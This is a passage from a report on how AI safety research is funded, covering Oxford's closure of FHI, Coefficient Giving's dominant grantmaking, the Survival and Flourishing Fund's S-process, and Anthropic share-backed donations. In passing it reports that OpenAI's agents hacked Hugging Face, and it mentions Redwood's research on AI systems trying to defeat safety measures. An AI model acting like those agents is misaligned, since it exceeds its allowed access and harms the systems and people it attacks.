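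The suspension probably did some harm of its own, because staff were trying to save FHI while the university refused to discuss its future with anyone except the director, whom it had forbidden to contact them. Staff considered at various times hiring a chief executive to work alongside Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, though they were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with the university. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer to physics, but Ough reports no proof of this.

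### Who was responsible

Former staff still disagree about who was to blame. Under Pablo's post, Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who dealt with the faculty for four years and helped set up CSER, replied that both sides contributed to the breakdown. He expected that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship would prove the largest single cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI before the freeze, so he is a better source on how the trouble began than on how it ended.

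Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but the lessons he draws at the end partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. He concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. Because he is defending the institute, these admissions deserve more weight than his complaints about the faculty. Still, poor diplomacy does not explain why it took 308 emails to get the university to release a grant it had already approved.

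FHI closed because Oxford withdrew its support, not because it ran out of money. It lost its employer, offices and computers, which no donor could replace within the university. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn in 2020, FHI could have lived on its reserves for some time while it looked for other donors. Relying on a host university is therefore a separate risk from relying on donors. We can't judge from FHI alone how large that risk usually is, and because of the freeze on fundraising, we can't know how much donors would still have given in 2023. None of these accounts suggests that an AI company was involved in the closure.

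### Where the staff and projects went

FHI's largest team had already left by the time the institute closed. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had started its Governance of AI Program in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. In 2021 the program became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it did so to escape restrictions the faculty's administration had imposed. The Centre's survival suggests that FHI might also have done better to leave the university, and Bostrom now wishes that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. But the governance team worked on practical policy questions, and probably found it easier to set up elsewhere than researchers studying the distant future would have.

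After the closure, Toby Ord, the author of a well-known book on existential risk, stayed in Oxford and worked on AI governance at the Martin School. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at FHI since 2011, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Others went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The research mostly continued, but much of it now depended on employers outside universities.

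### Cambridge and Oxford in 2026

Ough points to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a comparable body that managed to get along with the same philosophy faculty, and suggests that academics found its work easier to recognize. GPI began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million pledged by two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good and published widely in leading journals. One of them, David Thorstad, wrote papers challenging the case for spending heavily to reduce existential risk, one of Open Philanthropy's own priorities.

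The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its website lists its achievements, including 20 academic workshops, but gives no reason for closing, so there is no basis for calling it a second institute that Oxford's bureaucracy brought down, or one that its donors abandoned. Independence from a university does not guarantee survival either. GPI's close partner, the Forethought Foundation, belonged to a charity and shut down in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* page.

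CSER is still open and is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which listed 53 staff in 2026. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who used to work at GPI, works at another of the centres.

CSER relies on donors even though it is part of a university. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute's $1 million grant to the university paid for a full five-year position for CSER's next director. CSER could not have recruited one otherwise. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, and S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, replaced him in March 2025. Amadae studies nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, and in May 2026 Cambridge announced that it was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

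CSER also does the ordinary work of a university department. In December 2025 it advertised for an assistant professor who would both teach and do research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025). Teaching gives a university a reason to keep a centre, and FHI could not offer that reason because its staff had no duty to teach.

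Public money also supports some of the work. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertises a CSER job on a programme funded by UKRI, the British government's research funding body. The programme is meant to give the public and civil servants better access to research. That is worthwhile but only loosely connected with human extinction, as FHI's insurance project was. Both advertised jobs are fixed-term, so Cambridge, like Oxford, could shrink its centre by letting contracts expire.

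## Reliance on one main funder

A university faculty can close an institute it houses, as happened to FHI at Oxford. An institute outside a university avoids that risk but still needs donors, and in AI safety one donor is far larger than the rest. That donor is Coefficient Giving, which gave FHI £13.3 million when it was called Open Philanthropy and expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If it rejects an applicant, almost no other funder could give as much.

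### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

Most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, as Cari Tuna explains in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grants and recommend some to Good Ventures, which can decline them. The staff also advise other donors.

Open Philanthropy starts by choosing causes. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) says that all of them went through the same process, which looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. A problem is neglected if few others fund work on it, and tractable if money could realistically achieve something. Tuna warns that people may neglect a problem simply because it is very hard to make progress on. Good Ventures began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small and most people thought the risks speculative,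 so the cause was certainly neglected.

Specialist grantmakers then look for grants within each cause. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving hiring post from May 2026, describes how the AI teams find grants. Some begin with a proposal, which the grantmaker may reshape. Others renew support for past grantees, and the staff encourage the best grantees to grow quickly. For the rest, the staff decide what the field lacks, recruit someone to found an organization to provide it, and help the founder get started.

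The teams have moved towards founding organizations and closed a public request for proposals to make time for it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists projects they want, including policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. They say they rarely receive promising applications for such work. But a funder that designs an institute and recruits its founder has far more influence over the institute's agenda than one that answers an application.

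Coefficient Giving has also cut the number of people who must approve a grant. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the staff, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

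The drawback of this speed is that fewer people check each decision. According to the hiring post, a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. Its author added that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university and named four such hires who had done well. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

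### Its size and its share of the field

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026). The money went to all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four fifths of the total.

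*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 at about $2 billion. This looks low, because in July Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to the charity evaluator GiveWell, up from an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). If the whole gift counts towards 2026, it and the AI grants will come to $2 billion before any spending on biosecurity or animals.

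Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient Giving has not published what percentage of the field's money this is. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says only that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That would put AI safety funding at between $450 million and $750 million, and Coefficient Giving's $168 million at between 22 and 37 per cent of it. The true share was probably higher, because the $168 million does not seem to include grants for AI policy.

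An independent count gives a much larger share. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the EA Forum, estimates what each of 11 funders gave. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, based on adding up the grants on the funder's website. That is 72 per cent of the roughly $554 million given by all 11. For 2026 the bulletin forecasts about $1.78 billion in total, with $1 billion, or 56 per cent, from Coefficient Giving.

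These numbers are rough. The 2026 figure for the second-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, is double what it gave up to June. The list also counts some money twice, because one funder on it passes money to another, and omits Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Correcting either problem would raise Coefficient Giving's share. Adding governments, AI companies' own safety teams and donors who give directly, which the list leaves out, would lower it.

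*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, puts Coefficient Giving's share at 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding but does not explain how. It also gives $336 million both as the funder's total for AI safety since 2017 and as its total for all causes since 2011. The second total is far too low, since Smith puts the funder's giving so far at $7 billion. The bulletin's count is the best available, so Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025.

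### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A funder of this size can change what a field studies by dropping a subject. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas of work and would not, by default, take up new causes in the near term. The areas made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Good Ventures said that rapid growth had overstretched its leaders and that each new subject took a lot of their time. It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and was not a judgement on the value of the work.

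Good Ventures was then giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, according to a commenter on the EA Forum. Five per cent of that is $30 million, so the areas Good Ventures left could have received up to that much a year. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million to all its grantees in 2024, according to a copy of its yearly totals on Longterm Wiki.

Some of the subjects had few other backers. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, lost its main support for work on farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals, a member of its staff wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. Another donor promised to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The staff member thought Rethink Priorities had also missed out on significant money for research on whether digital minds could be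 sentient, but called that estimate speculative.

Research on digital minds shows how reliance on one funder can have a selection effect on what gets studied. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) reported that Open Philanthropy's staff were interested in funding research on whether such minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. No researcher had to change a conclusion, but the subject had less money, and anyone choosing a career could see that.

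Berger apologized to the affected grantees. He called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk" and said the staff would now need a stronger case before recommending grants that took up Good Ventures' limited time.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, gave a less flattering explanation on a podcast, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because the staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. If he is right, a good project with a harmless but odd-sounding purpose would go unfunded without anyone deciding it was risky.

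Habryka has a stake in this. According to a post in the same EA Forum discussion, he has said that Lightcone lost its funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The podcast's hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. They invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead, which they read out at the end.

Part of Habryka's account agrees with what the funders said. Both Good Ventures and Berger blamed a shortage of the donors' time, and Berger's higher bar for grants that needed much of it is close to the mechanism Habryka describes. Neither mentioned reputation when announcing the withdrawal, so his claim about reputation depends on his own word and that of people who agree with him.

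Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, had already answered similar complaints in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Some critics believed that Good Ventures would not fund any policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said that the boundary was unclear and excluded much less work than the critics claimed. His team recommended such projects to other donors. After years of searching, it had found only a few that were good enough, and he said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for more.

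A critic answered that the team had found so few people who could do the work because those people either did not know they could or had reason to stay away. The objection is fair, since a funder cannot easily tell how many proposals were never written. Muehlhauser invited the critic to send such people to him.

They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. The critic guessed that Good Ventures supplied 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue. Berger's later figures suggest that other donors accounted for perhaps 15 per cent of the total in 2024, which supports Muehlhauser. But the critic's guess excluded money that those donors would have given anyway, and nobody has measured how much that was.

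Muehlhauser tried to show that his colleagues were free to speak by posting examples of staff and grantees criticizing frontier AI companies. He corrected the list after readers found that it wrongly described two journalists as grantees. The examples are good evidence that grantees can criticize AI companies, but they don't show whether a grantee could lose its funding for publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz, which was the critic's other worry.

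In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told other donors that one reason to join was to support work that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. It estimated that it could usually offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has an obvious motive to say this to donors it wants to recruit. But if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the field's best projects were missing out on money because of Good Ventures' preferences.

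### Redwood Research's uneven income

Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, studies how to keep safety measures working even if an AI system tries to defeat them. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and still funds it. Redwood's tax filings, which ProPublica collects in *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show how much such an institute's income can vary.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
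|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

A charity's revenue in one year is a poor guide to its financial health, though *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the fall from $10 million to $22,060 and takes it as a sign of how fragile the field is. Under American accounting rules, a charity normally records an unconditional promise of several years' money as revenue when the donor makes it. The charity can then record little revenue in the following years even though it has plenty to spend. In 2021, Redwood took in six times what it spent, and it could pay for 2024 from savings. At the end of 2024, it still had enough for another two years at the same rate of spending.

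Redwood's spending fell by more than three quarters between 2023 and 2024, and its filings list four technical staff who left during 2023. The filings do not identify its donors or explain why contributions almost stopped, so the drop could be due to a funder's refusal, the timing of a grant or Redwood's decision to shrink.

Smith reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. This was slightly more than all the contributions Redwood had recorded in the previous four years. By September 2026, the funder's staff had recommended over $70 million more for the next two years, which would give Redwood about 12 times its 2024 spending in each year.

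Epoch AI's latest grant follows the same pattern. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of that sum, which is probably the first year's payment.

A long grant lets an institute's staff sign leases and publish unwelcome results without worrying about next month's salaries. But when the grant runs out, an institute that has hired for a budget of $35 million a year could not replace most of that money from smaller donors. In the bulletin's count for 2025, all funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $154 million combined.

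Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Each dollar they raise elsewhere can therefore let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Limiting each funder's share protects the grantees, but a shortage of smaller donors can then hold back a group the main funder would gladly support.

### The funder's answer to those it refuses

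Coordinal Research, a small start-up that built tools for AI safety, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its founder later wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He complained that he heard nothing during six-month grant cycles while he lived on his savings. He also thought the system produced too little work that would not happen otherwise.

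Coordinal is a weak test of that last claim, because several independent funders might also have refused to fund it. AI companies had released features similar to its own, and a friend of the founder could not work out how to use its app. The complaint about waiting is stronger, because someone with five possible funders can approach another while the first is deciding.

Coefficient Giving has not publicly explained this refusal, but its staff have described in general why they turn down or overlook good groups. A commenter on the hiring post, who had sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers so badly. He could immediately name five organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

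The post's author gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. It might be looking for other donors to depend less on Coefficient Giving. It might have uses for more money that would do some good, but less than other grants would. Or it might have found uses for more money since its last grant, or be waiting in a queue, and Coefficient Giving's staff had no time to review its case. Lack of staff time at one funder is a poor reason for a good institute to go without money, though hiring more grantmakers would solve that problem.

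The staff may also misjudge a whole area, and without other funders, good work in it could go unfunded. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had been supporting some of that research in the meantime.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the decision

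The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away far less money, $35 million in 2025, but it deliberately avoids relying on one person's judgement. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes its method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Twelve recommenders took part in the 2024 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided all the money.

Each recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The first dollar is usually worth the most, and beyond some amount more money is worth nothing. Tallinn likewise states how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers, and then a computer allocates the money in small steps.

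Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $600,000 to allocate among a research lab, a policy group and a forecasting project. Tallinn trusts them equally, so they take turns giving away $100,000 at a time. The numbers show how much each recommender values the next dollar.

| Applicant already has | Anna: lab | Anna: policy | Anna: forecasting | Ben: lab | Ben: policy | Ben: forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
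| Nothing | 10 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| $200,000 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| $300,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna goes first and gives to the lab, which she rates at 10. Ben gives to the forecasting project, which he rates at 9, on each of his three turns. On her second turn Anna still prefers the lab, now at 8, to the policy group at 7. By her third turn the lab has $200,000 and she rates another dollar there at only 6, so she gives to the policy group. The lab ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $100,000 and the forecasting project with $300,000.

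The forecasting project gets half the money although Anna thinks it is worthless. If the computer had averaged their numbers and given each $100,000 to the applicant with the highest average, the lab would have received $300,000 and the forecasting project $200,000. The S-process therefore favours applicants that one person loves over those that everyone finds acceptable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the system to do this.

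In its 2024 round, most of the money was allocated according to individual recommenders' views, and $1.69 million according to a simulated recommender who held the average view. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000, although two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. MIRI's $54,000 came entirely from one of the round's two smaller tracks, where three recommenders decided separately from the six on the main track.

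This method protects unusual ideas better than a system in which one grantmaker and one colleague decide. An applicant needs to excite only one of several people, and a recommender who misjudges a project can't veto it. But a bad project can also get through if it has one enthusiastic supporter.

The method also doesn't make the institutes less dependent on Tallinn, because he could adjust the final amounts and make grants that had not been endorsed through it. The sums are also much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. In the 2024 round, METR received $204,000 and Apollo Research $251,000, which would pay for one or two researchers.

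### Whether anyone else would have paid

The best defence of Coefficient Giving's dominance is that the field would hardly exist without it. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". After OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked Redwood for help. Some governments, including the US and the UK, have their own AI safety institutes, but Berger says these have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy can train people regulators could later hire.

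Coefficient Giving points to other work that it supported, including Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators now use on models before release, and Epoch AI's public data, which companies had little commercial reason to produce. It also supported MATS, a training programme that says 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. The funder chose these examples of its own successes, so they are weak evidence about its average grant, but they do show that it paid for useful work when most donors were not interested.

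Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was never the only funder. Tallinn, Thiel and Musk gave money to institutes before 2015 or soon after, and Oxford's Martin School kept FHI running for years. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has organized about $152 million in grants since 2019, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026. Without Open Philanthropy, the field would probably still have existed but been much smaller.

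That argument justifies the early spending better than it justifies having one funder of this size now. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that, as more money arrives, donors should build a second large funder instead of doubling the first, because Coefficient Giving already has enormous influence and is the main or only funder in some areas. A second funder would give rejected applicants somewhere else to go, but it would need its own experienced grantmakers, of whom there are very few, and would have to repeat some of Coefficient Giving's investigations.

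Coefficient Giving's AI grants are growing faster than ever. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. This is its largest AI safety grant so far and more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in 2025. But the bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding will fall from 72 to 56 per cent in 2026 because other funders are growing even faster. One of them is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Smith cites a May 2026 prediction by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that a new wave of philanthropy would come mainly from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Institutes may soon depend less on Good Ventures and more on the value of AI companies, although Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

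## Grants paid for by shares in AI companies

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 will probably make many of its 5,300 employees millionaires, and its founders are already billionaires. Many of them worry about AI safety and have promised to give away a large part of their shares. Institutes that study the dangers of Anthropic's products could therefore receive share-backed funding, meaning grants whose size depends on what shares in AI companies are worth.

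### From a share to a grant

Technology companies usually pay their staff partly in shares. The shares vest over several years, which means that employees come to own them bit by bit as long as they stay. Because shares in a private company are hard to sell, some companies arrange a tender offer, in which approved buyers purchase shares from staff at a fixed price. Anthropic opened one in early 2026 for up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees who would sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

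The shares sold for $25.91 each. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the sellers included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Employees who kept their shares did better, since the company listed at $83 a share.

After a listing, anyone can buy the shares, but employees usually have to wait before selling theirs, so that a rush of sales doesn't push down the price. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a post on the EA Forum, puts the wait at 180 days for the average employee, or until about May 2027. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before then, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

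American tax law makes it attractive to donate shares instead of cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income and avoid tax on the gain. Suppose an employee in California has shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing. Longterm Wiki estimates that selling them first would incur about 37 per cent in tax, leaving about $630,000 to give. If the employee donates the shares directly, the charity gets the full $1 million. Several members of Congress have complained about the lost revenue.

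Many donors put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that specializes in holding such gifts. They give up the shares permanently and claim the tax deduction at once, but can recommend at any later time which charities should receive the money. The charity that runs the account legally owns the assets and nearly always follows the donor's recommendations. Once it sells the shares and puts the proceeds elsewhere, a fall in the company's share price no longer affects the account.

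Private foundations must give away about 5 per cent of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. Money can therefore stay in these funds for years after the donor has announced the gift and claimed the tax deduction. The EA Forum post gives the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest that money from the listing is expected to reach them, and institutes will get it later.

### How Anthropic matches employees' gifts

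When employees donate their shares, Anthropic adds some of its own. It adds three shares for each one donated by early employees, but only one for each donated by anyone whose job offer dates from 17 May 2024 or later. When the terms became less generous, *akrolsmir's shortform* asked whether existing employees would lose the better terms, but they have kept them.

An employee who donates $1 million of shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity under the old terms or $2 million under the new ones. Selling the shares first and paying tax would leave $630,000 to donate. Early employees who plan to support a charity thus have a strong incentive to donate their shares directly.

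Matching also makes it less clear whose money an institute is taking. If Anthropic's match goes to the same charity as an early employee's gift, Anthropic provides three quarters of the total, even though the employee chose the charity. An institute that accepts gifts from employees but refuses company money would have to decide whether the match counts as the employee's money or the company's.

According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in the scheme. Protos found that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares that employees had given in August. Anthropic settled the expense in October by handing over about 28 million shares. The employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many of them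 were on the old terms.

Anthropic has set aside over 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. That is about 20 times the size of the October transfer. TechCrunch estimated that the employees' pledges could be worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion.

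If both estimates are right, the average match is 2.3 shares for each one given, which means that early employees on the old terms pledged roughly two thirds of the shares. With the match included, they would direct nearly four fifths of the combined $76 billion, so their views will matter a great deal to AI safety institutes. They are probably a small minority of the present staff, and many of them joined when Anthropic was known mainly for its concern about safety.

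Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity also gain some say in how the company is run. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees hold a special class of share that carries votes on certain matters but no right to any money. How many votes they get depends almost entirely on how much they have pledged to charity. The matching shares that Anthropic gives to charities have no votes until someone sells them.

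### FTX and the Future Fund

Institutes have previously made plans that depended on a young company's wealth. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. His foundation's Future Fund promised grants to many nonprofits connected with the movement. FTX collapsed that November, after customers tried to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had misused their deposits. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

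Nonprofits that had counted on the Future Fund's promises did not get the money. Some that had already received grants faced demands to pay them back, known as clawbacks. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover gifts it made before the collapse and use them to repay its creditors. A nonprofit could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of the $580 million funding round that Tallinn joined in 2022. In 2024 the administrators sold most of this stake for $884 million to repay customers. The shares they sold would later have been worth far more, as Anthropic's share price rose about fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing.

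The danger of clawbacks mostly does not apply to grants paid for by Anthropic shares. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and donates to effective altruist causes, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. Shares in a donor-advised fund already belong to a charity, so Anthropic's creditors would have no claim on them. The shares might become worthless, but an institute that had already spent a grant would not have to return it.

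Anthropic also has a real business, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by thezvi's count. With commitments of that size, it could lose much of its value if demand for its models stopped growing, even if no one committed fraud.

The other important difference is the number of donors. The Future Fund's money came from one man and his close colleagues, whereas about half of Anthropic's employees have joined its donation scheme. If one employee loses interest in AI safety, the others can keep giving. But their wealth depends on the same share price, so having many donors offers little protection if the price falls.

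FTX also showed that a nonprofit can suffer by relying on money it has not yet received, which is still a risk. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That may be their intention, but Coefficient Giving still supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

### Moskovitz and Tuna's shares in Anthropic

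Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also have ties to Anthropic, because Moskovitz invested in its first funding round. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They did not name the nonprofit.

Reports put the stake at $500 million, while posts on social media claim that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares. Neither figure is confirmed, but they could describe the same shares at different times. Anthropic's shares sold for $5.61 in March 2025, adjusted for a later split. A stake worth $500 million at that price would have been worth about $7.4 billion at the listing. If the $500 million figure was instead based on the September 2025 price of $14.10, the stake would have been worth only about $2.9 billion by then.

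This arithmetic does not show who holds the shares. Good Ventures is a nonprofit, so the spokesperson's statement is consistent with Good Ventures holding them but does not confirm it. The 2025 tax return for Good Ventures should eventually show whether it received them.

If the higher figure is right, Anthropic shares make up a large part of what the couple have left to give. Transformer's estimates in March 2026 implied that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion, but we don't know whether this included the shares. Either way, Coefficient Giving's budget probably depends more on Anthropic's success than its origins in Facebook wealth would suggest.

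Giving away the shares removes one conflict of interest but not all of them. The couple can no longer become richer if Anthropic does well, so they personally have less to lose from strict regulation. But they presumably still want to do as much good as possible, and the nonprofit can fund more of it if the shares rise in value. The transfer reduces the conflict most if the nonprofit sells the shares, and the couple have not said whether it has.

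TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger has said Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of the $7 billion it had directed by then came from Facebook wealth. But its budget may rely more on Anthropic in future if the company's employees give through it. It openly looks for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year.

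### Pledges, projections and payments

News reports about AI philanthropy often combine promises, estimates of what shares might be worth, and payments, though only a few of the figures are payments. The table lists the main figures.

| Source of the money | Amount | What the figure represents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledge of 80% of their shares, at the listing price | KSL |
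| Anthropic's employees | $23 billion | Estimated value of their pledges | UA.News |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | Estimated value of shares it may owe on those pledges | UA.News |
| Anthropic's match for gifts made in August 2026 | $2 billion | Shares handed over in October | Protos |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Shares set aside, at about $95 each | UA.News |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | Estimated value of its 26% stake in OpenAI | Olson |
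| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Planned spending in 2026 | TNW |

The founders pledged a fraction of their shares, so the value of the pledge changes with the share price. Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Its value had tripled by the listing, although the founders had pledged nothing more, and it could also fall.

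It is also hard to predict when these donors will give. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, pointed to "value drift", in which people gradually abandon their ideals. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth, though he thinks the urgency of AI may lead these donors to give sooner.

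The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026, holds about 850 million shares, or 5 per cent of the company. It can receive another two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises far enough above the listing price, starting at $124.50 a share. Counting the fund and existing pledges, roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic is dedicated to what the company calls the public good, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

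This fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund does not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Because the promised money still belongs to the company, the fund resembles the Future Fund more than an employee's donor-advised fund does.

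The Public Benefit Fund may not support safety institutes. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company, and its example of the fund's work is helping people whose jobs AI affects. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to that problem, according to its announcement, though UA.News describes this as the fund's first commitment.

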